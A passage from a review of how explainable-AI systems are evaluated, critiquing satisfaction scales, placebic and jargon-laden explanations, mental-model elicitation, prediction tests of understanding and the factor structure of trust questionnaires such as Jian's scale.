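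Later papers do not always describe or reproduce the satisfaction scale accurately. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 article but describes a scale with eight items. It also says that pilot studies established the scale's construct and discriminant validity, which overstates what could be learned from eight volunteers. *Beyond Satisfaction* refers to Hoffman's scale and uses what it calls a "similar list of questions", but one of its statements, "I enjoyed the AI agent", resembles nothing in the original.

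According to Hein and colleagues, researchers commonly mix and modify items from several questionnaires or write a single item of their own. This may suit a particular study, but the evidence for the original scale no longer applies. Readers can't tell how much the items differ from the original unless the researchers publish the exact wording, and two studies that both report "satisfaction" may have measured quite different things.

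### Later instruments

Several teams have tried to improve on the 2018 scale.

| Instrument | What people rate | Items | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | An explanation they have received | 8 (7 in the 2023 version) | Very small test with raters |
| System Causability Scale | The quality of a system's explanations | 10 | One small pilot study, in medicine |
| Silva and colleagues' survey | The explanations and suggestions of an AI agent | 30 | Long, and specific to AI agents |
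| XEQ | A whole exchange with an explainable system | 18 | Tested on two applications |
| TechTra | How transparent a product seems, and how transparent it should be | 10 for each | Covers perceptions and not actual understanding |

Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020 and based it on a well-known usability questionnaire. *Measures for explainable AI* observes that the scale combines the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction, so a low score could reflect either. Silva and colleagues' 2022 survey covers transparency, usability and simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the system's output. A questionnaire can only record whether people believe they could predict it. Silva and colleagues also proposed a 14-item version, but Hein and colleagues note that it still needed validation.

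XEQ has had much more testing. Wijekoon and colleagues wanted it to rate a whole exchange, such as a conversation in which an applicant asks why a bank refused a loan, what would help next time and how the bank calculated a score. They collected 33 items from earlier instruments, wrote seven more about interaction and cut the total to 32. Thirteen XAI experts then rated how relevant and clear each item was. Normally at least 78% of experts must consider an item relevant, but the team relaxed this slightly and kept four items that only 10 of the 13 had approved, including "The experience was satisfying".

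They showed the resulting 18 items to 238 participants who had explored an exchange with either a chatbot that recommended university courses or a website that handled welfare applications. Each exchange was either good or deliberately poor. The poor ones gave less varied explanations that did not match the user's question or level of knowledge. The good exchanges averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

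But individual scores overlapped a great deal. A simple classifier trained on people's answers identified which version they had seen 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the reported effect size of 1.76 standard deviations, which should allow about 81% accuracy if scores follow a bell curve. XEQ can probably compare the averages of two large groups, but one user's score is weak evidence of the quality of the exchange.

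Thirty-five participants also answered again four weeks later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76, which is decent evidence of stability. The claim that XEQ measures four separate dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement) is less convincing. Exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, found a single dominant factor, and alpha was 0.96. Apparently, people who liked the exchange rated it highly on everything. A designer who adds a feature to fix a low utility score may therefore be responding to general displeasure rather than a specific problem with utility.

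TechTra measures perceived and desired transparency separately. It pairs statements such as "It seems transparent to me how the technological product works" with versions beginning "It should be transparent to me". When Hein and colleagues asked 191 people about washing machines, YouTube and AI chatbots, participants found the chatbots the least transparent and wanted the most transparency from them. Across participants, perceived and desired transparency were not significantly correlated. A low rating for perceived transparency may therefore be harmless if the user doesn't want to know more, which a satisfaction scale alone would not show.

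In another of their studies, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot that estimated their age and identified a plant. Only some of them heard the robot explain how it did this. Perceived transparency averaged 4.69 out of 7 with the explanation and 3.96 without it. But the process that the robot described never took place. A hidden operator was controlling the robot, and its age estimate was the age that the participant had entered on a form, plus one year.

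Hein and colleagues state that their scales do not measure whether users understand the technology accurately, so this result does not mean the scales failed. It would be a serious problem for anyone who treated a high rating as evidence of understanding.

### Explanations without information

Psychologists call a statement placebic if it sounds like an explanation but conveys nothing new. The term comes from 1978 experiments by Langer and colleagues, which found that people would accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience to them was small. If users are just as satisfied with placebic explanations as with real ones, a satisfaction scale cannot detect whether an explanation has any content.

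*Beyond Satisfaction* tests this with the US Social Security pension. People who start drawing it later receive more each month but for fewer years, so the best starting age depends on how long they will live and, for couples, on both spouses' benefits. The researchers divided 189 participants into three equal groups and had them choose starting ages for ten invented cases. After each case, one group saw only the correct answer. The second group also saw a placebic explanation, for instance that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third group saw the answer and what the researchers call an actionable explanation, for instance that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

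In this test, the group with actionable explanations was off by 2.52 years on average, the placebic group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. It also earned significantly higher bonus payments than the group without explanations, but its average error was not significantly lower.

Only one of the three ratings supports the researchers' conclusion that users found placebic and actionable explanations equally satisfying. That rating was satisfaction with the agent, where the two groups' averages were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Two of the three statements behind it were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it. For satisfaction with the practice session and for how much the explanations had helped, the data established neither a difference nor equivalence. The helpfulness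 rating, which is the closest of the three to Hoffman's scale, leaned toward the actionable explanations.

The researchers expected placebic explanations to be more satisfying than none, but satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly between those groups. They suspect that ratings depended more on how well people thought they had done, since participants with smaller errors gave higher ratings for the practice session and for helpfulness. This is plausible because the survey came after a test in which participants saw their errors case by case. If so, easy test cases could improve an explanation's ratings.

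Other experiments with placebic explanations have had mixed results, and most of those reviewed in *Beyond Satisfaction* measured something other than satisfaction. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that real and placebic explanations were equally effective at making a system that recommended healthy choices seem more trustworthy. Nourani and colleagues, by contrast, found that meaningful and meaningless heatmaps on images led to different levels of confidence. In a study by Liu, placebic explanations increased trust only when participants believed they came from a human. People sometimes notice that an explanation is empty, so empty explanations are most dangerous when people have little reason to look closely or too little knowledge to judge.

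### Jargon and detail

Jargon makes an explanation harder to judge. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon could make scientific explanations more satisfying even though it made them less comprehensible, because laypeople assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the explanation. An earlier abstract by Cruz and Lombrozo reports that jargon increases satisfaction when explanations are incomplete. Its three experiments have the same sample sizes as the first three of the nine, so it probably describes the same data and is not a separate confirmation.

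These experiments were about science, but people could easily make the same mistake with explanations of AI systems. In one of Wijekoon and colleagues' example conversations, a bank's chatbot tells a rejected applicant that their "consolidated risk marker" was 77 and that it would help to get it above 88. The applicant asks how the bank calculates the marker. Someone less persistent might assume that the term meant something precise and rate the explanation highly for completeness without knowing how to raise the number.

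Detail can have a similar effect. Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes research by Zemla and colleagues in which people gave higher ratings to explanations that contained more mechanisms or more detail. Ratings also rose when the parts fitted together well and when readers thought an expert had written the explanation. Other studies, with different participants and materials, found a preference for simpler explanations, so people will not always rate complex ones higher. But two of Hoffman's eight items cover detail and completeness, and a long, fluent and technical explanation has an advantage on both, even if the user learns nothing from it.

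Jargon is a particular problem for the first item, which asks users whether they understand how the tool works. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking users to restate the explanation in their own words before they rate it. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, this can correct users' tendency to overestimate their understanding, so their later rating should be better informed.

### The case for measuring satisfaction

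The best argument for satisfaction scales is that people may refuse to use a system whose explanations they dislike, even if the system is accurate and its explanations perform well in a laboratory. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful way to evaluate an explainable system may be to see how easily prospective users adopt it. They quote an account of early medical diagnosis programs, whose developers began to build in explanations after finding that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith.

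Hein and colleagues make a related case for studying how people experience a technology. Too little transparency can leave users unable to resolve errors, while too much can overwhelm them and make them less willing to use the product. Only users can report which they feel. Designers can also use satisfaction ratings to identify a specific complaint, such as missing information about accuracy, if they look at the individual items.

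However, Hoffman and colleagues themselves expect that shallow explanations will satisfy many users, in the sense that they will be willing to adopt the system. If so, satisfaction could predict adoption well but reveal very little about whether people use the system wisely. A placebic explanation that persuaded doctors to adopt an unreliable tool would count as a success by this standard, even if the tool harmed their patients.

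Researchers can also observe adoption. They could let people switch between versions of the same tool with and without explanations, and record which version they choose and whether they are still using it weeks later. If satisfaction scores collected on the first day predicted those choices, the scale would have a kind of criterion validity that the 2018 study never tested.

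## Testing what the user understood

A user can adopt a system and like its explanations without knowing how it works. To find out what users know, researchers have to give them a task that depends on that knowledge, such as explaining the system in their own words or predicting its next output. These tests take longer to run and score than a questionnaire. They are worth the extra time mainly because people judge their own understanding badly.

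### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

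People reported understanding something better before they tried to explain it than afterwards. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as movie plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found this overestimation in experts as well as novices.

It also occurs with AI. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. Participants used a spreadsheet-like display based on SHAP, a common feature-attribution method. Non-technical users built up a picture of the whole model from explanations of single predictions, but they felt they understood the model less well when the researchers examined their understanding.

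One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. The first item on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, about whether users understand how the tool works, has the same ambiguity. A loan officer who knows what the 60-point threshold means could honestly agree with the item without knowing how the model treats missing records.

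When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, the size of the drop does not show what they failed to understand. Meyers and colleagues (2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers these ratings, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. To find the gaps in understanding, researchers have to examine the explanations people gave.

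### Drawing out a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways to elicit a mental model, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Six of them cover most of what an evaluator needs.

| Method | What the participant does | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Talks through their reasoning while doing a task | How they reason, in rich detail | Knowledge the task never requires |
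| Teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | Gaps and false beliefs that nobody thought to ask about | Knowledge they can't put into words |
| Diagramming | Draws the parts of the system and the links between them | How they think the parts fit together | Whether they can apply the knowledge |
| Glitch detection | Looks for errors planted in an explanation | Particular misconceptions | Anything unrelated to the planted errors |
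| ShadowBox Lite | Lists good and bad points of an explanation, then sees an expert's list | A quick view of their beliefs | Much of the full mental model |
| Prediction | Forecasts the system's output for test cases | Whether their expectations match its behavior | The reasons behind the forecast |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether loan officers realize that the bank's model counts a missing credit record as zero years of credit. In a think-aloud session, an officer might talk in detail about the bar chart, but missing records will not come up unless one of the applications has one. In a teach-back, the officer might say that the model "looks at how long people have had credit", which is true but doesn't show whether the officer knows how it treats missing records. A follow-up question can help, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking whether the person can imagine situations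 where the system would give a wrong answer.

Glitch detection is more direct. The researcher could add a false sentence to the explanation, saying that the model sets aside applications with missing records for a person to check, and count how many officers object. This tests only for the misconception the researcher already had in mind. Officers may also explain the problem away. Psychologists call such arguments knowledge shields, because people use them to protect an oversimplified view.

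Some of these methods take much more work than others. Think-aloud sessions and interviews produce long transcripts to analyze, and the quality of an interview depends on the interviewer's skill. The drawback of teach-back is that explaining something improves people's understanding of it. Officers who have just explained the model may predict its outputs better than colleagues who haven't. A researcher who uses both teach-back and a prediction test should run the prediction test first or give the two tests to different people.

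Researchers also need to be clear about what the mental model represents. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake online reviews. Participants mentioned cues such as first-hand detail, a coherent story and plausible emotion. The researchers then had a language model write explanations based on those cues, and 166 people compared them with highlighted words, a standard form of feature attribution. They rated the written explanations higher on qualities including understandability and satisfaction.

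But the interviews captured people's ideas about fake reviews, not about the AI that detects them. An explanation that matches how people already think will probably seem clear, even if the detector relies on different patterns. Only a test of what users believe about the detector would show whether the explanation had misled them.

### Scoring an account of cruise control

After a participant describes a system, someone has to judge how good the description is. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with ShadowBox Lite and the question of how a car's cruise control works. The participant reads an explanation of how a control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation from a magnet mounted on the shaft and calculates the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage. The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until someone disengages it.

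In the sample answer, the participant agrees that the unit needs the car's speed but doubts that it "detects the engine speed". That claim is not in the explanation. The participant has apparently confused the engine with the drive shaft.

To turn answers into numbers, the researcher breaks the expert's explanation into concepts, such as "car speed", relations, such as "mounted on", and propositions, which link concepts through a relation. Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. They print only two of the propositions, but a natural way to get six is:

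1. The magnet is mounted on the drive shaft.
2. The control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation.
3. The control unit calculates the car's speed.
4. The control unit controls an electric motor.
5. The motor is connected to the accelerator linkage.
6. The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until it is disengaged.

The participant's score is the share of these propositions that appear in their account. Suppose a driver writes that the control unit works out the car's speed and controls a motor connected to the accelerator, and that it brakes when the car ahead slows down. That account contains propositions 3, 4 and 5, so the driver scores 3 out of 6, or 50%. The researcher can score concepts and relations in the same way.

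Hoffman and colleagues' wording also allows researchers to calculate the share of the participant's statements that match the expert's. Three of the driver's four statements match, which gives 75%. This figure measures accuracy, while the first measures completeness. Researchers should report both, since a driver who wrote only that the unit calculates the car's speed would score 100% for accuracy but 17% for completeness.

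In this example, the false belief about braking matters most because it could cause a crash. Yet it does not affect the completeness score and lowers accuracy by only 25 points, as much as a harmless mistake about the magnet would. A researcher could give more weight to propositions that affect how people use the system, but choosing the weights would require judgment.

To score a participant's account of an AI system, researchers also need an expert's account to compare it with. Hoffman and colleagues note that their cruise-control text could just as easily have come from an explainable AI system. If researchers use the AI's explanation as the standard, participants who remember it well will get high scores even if the explanation describes the model wrongly.

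### Predicting the output

Prediction tests avoid this problem because they compare the person's answer with what the model does. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two ways to test simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts what the model will do if the input is changed in a specific way. With a model that scores loan applicants, a person doing forward simulation would predict a new applicant's score. In counterfactual simulation, the person might predict whether an applicant who scored 56 would reach 60 if she borrowed $2,000 less.

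People can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, by using common sense or by studying examples of its outputs. The measure of an explanation is therefore the difference it makes:

effect = prediction accuracy with explanations − prediction accuracy without explanations.

If loan officers correctly predict 70% of the model's decisions with bar charts and 62% without them, the effect of the charts is 8 percentage points. A negative effect means that the explanations misled people.

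The test doesn't measure understanding if the explanation gives away the answer. LIME, a method that approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum, displays the predicted output along with the weights. Someone who sees a LIME explanation of the case they have to predict can therefore read off the answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports that three earlier studies used the same cases for explanation and prediction. Written explanations from language models can also reveal the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoided this by showing only explanations based on features of the input.

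Leaks can also come from the choice of test cases. Hase and Bansal's models were right 81% to 83% of the time, so a participant could have predicted their outputs about that well just by giving the correct answer to every question. The researchers therefore included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, which reduced this strategy's expected score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, each change had an even chance of altering the output, so participants gained nothing by always predicting the model's original output. Participants also had to answer every question, so that an explanation covering only a few easy cases would not have an unfair advantage.

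### The first controlled experiments

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation for models that predicted whether a movie review was positive or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Their participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and predicted 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original outputs.

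The researchers collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests. Without explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs for the reviews and 71% for the income data. LIME improved accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points. Explanations that showed a similar known case, called a prototype, improved accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points. No other gain was statistically significant, even for a version that combined several kinds of explanation.

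Both gains are tentative. The researchers made 20 such comparisons, so they could expect about one significant result by chance. The margins of error were around 9 or 10 points, so the study could have missed useful effects of the other methods. Participants also had a second chance to study the examples before the forward test, which may have contributed to any improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations alone. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much this helped.

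One of the failures shows why counterfactual questions are hard. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. According to an explanation from a method called Anchor, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. The explanation covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict the new rating. The rating turned negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

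The results also depend on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested feature attributions with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. The same method varied widely across scenarios in how much it helped people understand the system. A good result on loan applications is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of explanation will work on X-rays.

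### Predicting the model but missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied how they presented the model itself. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw the model as a black box. All participants saw the same apartments, and the predictions for nearly all of the apartments were the same in every condition.

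In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided among these four versions and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed its prediction for each apartment before seeing it. As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature formula came closest. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The eight-feature formula contained everything they needed, but they would have had to do a lot of arithmetic to use it.

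The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who had seen a formula corrected the price less than people with the black box, even though they were in the best position to spot the error because they knew how much each bathroom added. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

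In the later experiments, when participants estimated the prices themselves before hearing of the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. So people in the earlier experiments had probably been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. They knew what the model would predict but had not considered when it would be wrong, and a good mental model includes both.

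### Counterfactuals with ranges

A more recent experiment shows how much findings about understanding depend on the test used to measure it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with help from an AI. One group saw no explanations, another saw feature importance scores, and two saw counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives exact values, such as the living area at which the AI would have valued the house €50,000 lower. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature. The researchers expected ranges to teach people more about the model's general behavior.

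The researchers report that interval explanations clearly improved understanding of the model. They base this on the first 20 houses, for which participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The interval group's estimates were significantly closer than those of the group with no explanations, while the other two groups' were not. But the researchers did not compare what the four groups knew about the AI. Participants could have done well on this task just by staying close to the AI's prediction, and the interval group chose to rely on the AI more often later in the study.

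The next 20 houses were a better test because participants had to estimate the AI's prediction before seeing it or any explanation. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups. Practice may have evened out the groups, since all participants, including those without explanations, learned the AI's actual prediction after each estimate. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations did not help people replicate the AI's predictions. Ranges may help people use a prediction they can see, but the study did not establish that ranges help them understand the model.

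### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

A language model's fluent explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer, but the explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model would do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, such as "Do all birds fly?" followed by "Do some birds fly?" They predicted GPT-4's answer to the second question before and after seeing its explanation of the first answer.

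Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people predict the model, but the improvement is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Since accuracy barely changed, most of the rise in confidence was unwarranted. Some of it may have come from seeing the question a second time.

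Participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that it would also describe police work as dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question.

Participants' accuracy without an explanation also depended on the type of question. They were right 82% of the time when the second question differed from the first only in a word like "all" or "some", often because they assumed the answer would stay the same. When the second question changed a background assumption, their accuracy fell to 36%, worse than guessing. An evaluator could therefore make explanations look useless by choosing questions that people can already answer.

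Because studies with people are slow, researchers often use a second AI model to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* justifies this by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgments of how useful explanations are. Hong and Roth's results give less support for using AI judges. Across three language models, explanations improved a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

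AI judges also disagree with one another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five AI models as predictors, ranging from a small open model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from ordinary language models did not help any of them. After the researchers trained the language models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A result from one AI judge may therefore not hold for another, let alone for a person.

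*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares results with and without the explanation, as Hong and Roth do. This comparison is worth the extra effort because 63.4% might have looked like a modest success if researchers had tested people only with explanations.

### Feeling able to predict

A quicker approach is to ask people whether they feel able to predict the system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire for this. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and the score is the average. The researchers started with 60 candidate statements and narrowed them down with help from six experts, interviews with 25 people and a study of 200 more.

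In that study, participants saw examples of how an invented system sorted colored shapes into two classes. The researchers varied the number of examples and how consistent the system was. Scores differed between the versions, as they should, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.96. The items were meant to cover three aspects of predictability, but scores on the three were so closely correlated that a single total is probably enough.

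Schuff and colleagues then tested whether scores on the scale tracked people's ability to predict a program's output, a check that few questionnaire developers make. Another 200 people studied 20 outputs of a simple program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive, predicted its output for new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between their scores and their accuracy was 0.05, which is close to zero and not statistically significant.

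The researchers still report that the scale predicts accuracy, based on a more flexible statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for trust, time spent and several other factors. In that model, higher scores went with moderately higher accuracy. The connection may be real, but it is of little use to someone who has only the questionnaire. A designer who learns that users gave an average of 6 out of 7 can't conclude that they predict the system well.

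Changes to the system had similar results. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less accurately but did not rate it as significantly less predictable. With only 25 people at each level of noise, the study could have missed a small drop in ratings. Explanations with highlighted words led to higher ratings than bar charts with the same information, but not to better predictions. Schuff and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. People had their own opinions about whether a review was positive, but not about the invented shapes, and may have mistaken those opinions for knowledge of the program.

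### Does good prediction show understanding?

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do, at least in simple cases, but someone who predicts correctly may not understand the system. Suppose a loan officer predicts the bank model's decision on 100 applications, two of which have missing credit records. An officer who knows nothing about how the model treats missing records could still score 98% by getting the others right. That score would be accurate, but it would hide the most important gap in the officer's understanding. Testing the officer on a separate set of applications with missing records would reveal that gap.

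People can also make the right prediction for the wrong reason. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend that participants explain each prediction and rate their confidence in it. The explanations take time to analyze, but they can show whether an officer knew the rule or guessed. Confidence ratings help identify people who are confident but wrong, who are probably in more danger than those who know they are guessing.

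People can understand a system and still predict its output poorly. If the output is partly random, even the system's designer can't predict every case. An auditor may understand that a model penalizes certain neighborhoods but be unable to calculate anyone's score. Researchers can allow for this by asking participants which way the output would change instead of its exact value, or by comparing participants' scores with the best score anyone could achieve.

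Different tests of understanding can also produce different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that elicitation methods can converge, but also a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better. Results can differ even between two kinds of prediction test. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the prototype explanations improved counterfactual prediction by 9.53 points but were associated with a 2.64-point drop in forward prediction, though that drop was well within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the case in question.

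Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method. When the methods disagree, the best guide to which result to believe is what the user has to do. A loan officer, for example, has to recognize the applications that the model will misjudge. Whether the officer can do this shows whether they understand the model well enough for the job, regardless of how accurately they can diagram it.

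## Trust questionnaires and what they measure

Trusting a model is different from understanding it. A loan officer may know which applications the bank's model will misjudge and still not trust it with the rest. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. According to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a 2021 review found 30 separate scales for trust in technology, as well as many single questions.

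In a meta-analysis first released in 2023, Razin and Feigh matched the terms that the best-validated questionnaires use for the parts of trust and combined the results into one model. A shared vocabulary makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't let researchers convert a score on one scale into a score on another.

### Three general scales

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable".

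Jian and colleagues derived these items from people's ratings of how closely various words relate to trust and distrust. The two sets of ratings were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96), so the researchers treated trust and distrust as two ends of one dimension. But the ratings are evidence about what the words mean, and they don't rule out that a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

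Madsen and Gregor's scale, also from 2000, divides trust into five parts. Three concern how reliable, technically competent and understandable people think the system is. The other two, faith and personal attachment, are closer to feelings. Because the scale counts understandability as part of trust, an explanation that made a system seem easier to understand would raise the trust score even if people were no more willing to depend on the system. Researchers who want to know whether understanding leads to trust should therefore score the understandability items separately.

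Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the existing scales and found many of them too specific to one experiment or application to use for explainable AI. They proposed a scale of eight items, each rated from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). Only one item, "I am wary of the [tool]", is negative. Another item is that the tool's outputs are very predictable, but agreeing with it doesn't necessarily indicate trust, because a tool that is always wrong is also predictable.

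### How factor analysis works

Researchers use factor analysis to check whether they can reasonably combine answers to 12 items into one score. A factor is an unobserved quality that would explain why the answers rise and fall together. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which items belong to which factor. Software then estimates each item's loading, the strength of its connection to the factor.

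If one factor explains all the correlations among the items, the correlation between any two items should equal the product of their loadings. If "reliable" has a loading of 0.9 and "dependable" a loading of 0.8, the model implies a correlation of 0.72. If people's answers actually correlate at 0.90, the model underestimates the correlation by 0.18.

Fit indices summarize such errors across the whole questionnaire. The SRMR reflects their typical size. The RMSEA also adjusts for the model's complexity, so a model doesn't look good merely because it is flexible. Lower values are better for both. The CFI compares the model with a baseline in which no items are related, and its best possible value is 1.

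The main choice in modeling Jian's scale is between one factor and two. The two-factor model has only one extra parameter, the correlation between trust and distrust. If that correlation were −1, the two models would be equivalent.

### A test with chatbots and cars

Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,500 US adults online and kept 1,485 after checking the quality of their answers. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, with one system performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, saying, for example, that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

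After each video, participants answered Jian's 12 items, with "AI" in place of "system", for a total of 2,970 responses. The scores differed greatly between good and bad systems. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the bad one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. The results for the cars were similar. Both sets of items were internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust.

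But the one-factor model fitted badly.

| Index | Researchers' criterion | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The two-factor model fit clearly better, and the researchers recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. However, its RMSEA of 0.103 is still well above their own limit, so neither model fits the data well by that measure.

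The results in an earlier draft were less favorable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had dropped two items, "I am wary of the AI" and "I am familiar with the AI", and tested the two-factor model separately for each video. The fit was adequate only for the video of the bad chatbot (RMSEA = 0.064), while the other three videos had RMSEAs between 0.109 and 0.120. The published version keeps all 12 items and reports the fit only for all the responses together.

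There were good reasons to drop those two items in the draft. The wariness item was related about equally to both factors, perhaps because a careful user can be wary of a system they trust. The familiarity item had little in common with the rest, which makes sense because someone may be familiar with a system that has failed them for years.

Scharowski and colleagues report a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust scores, much weaker than the near-perfect negative correlation that Jian and colleagues found. Part of the −0.70 comes from combining scores for good and bad systems, because a video of a car apparently about to hit someone lowers trust and raises distrust in almost everyone. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Viewers who trusted a system more than others did would usually distrust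 it less, but there were many exceptions.

The participants also only watched videos. They rated the risk in the good chatbot's video at 8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, so there was little of the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

### Opposite answers with similar scores

Many researchers combine Jian's 12 items into one score. They reverse the five distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all 12. People with very different answers can therefore get the same score.

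Suppose one participant answers 7 to every item. The seven trust items contribute 49 points and the five reversed distrust items contribute 5, for an average of 54/12, or 4.5. Another participant answers 1 to every item. The trust items contribute 7 points and the reversed distrust items contribute 35, for an average of 42/12, or 3.5.

| Answer to every item | Combined score | Trust score | Distrust score |
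|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

These two participants chose opposite ends of the scale on every item, but their combined scores are one point apart, on either side of the midpoint. A reader who saw only the combined scores would conclude that both had moderate trust.

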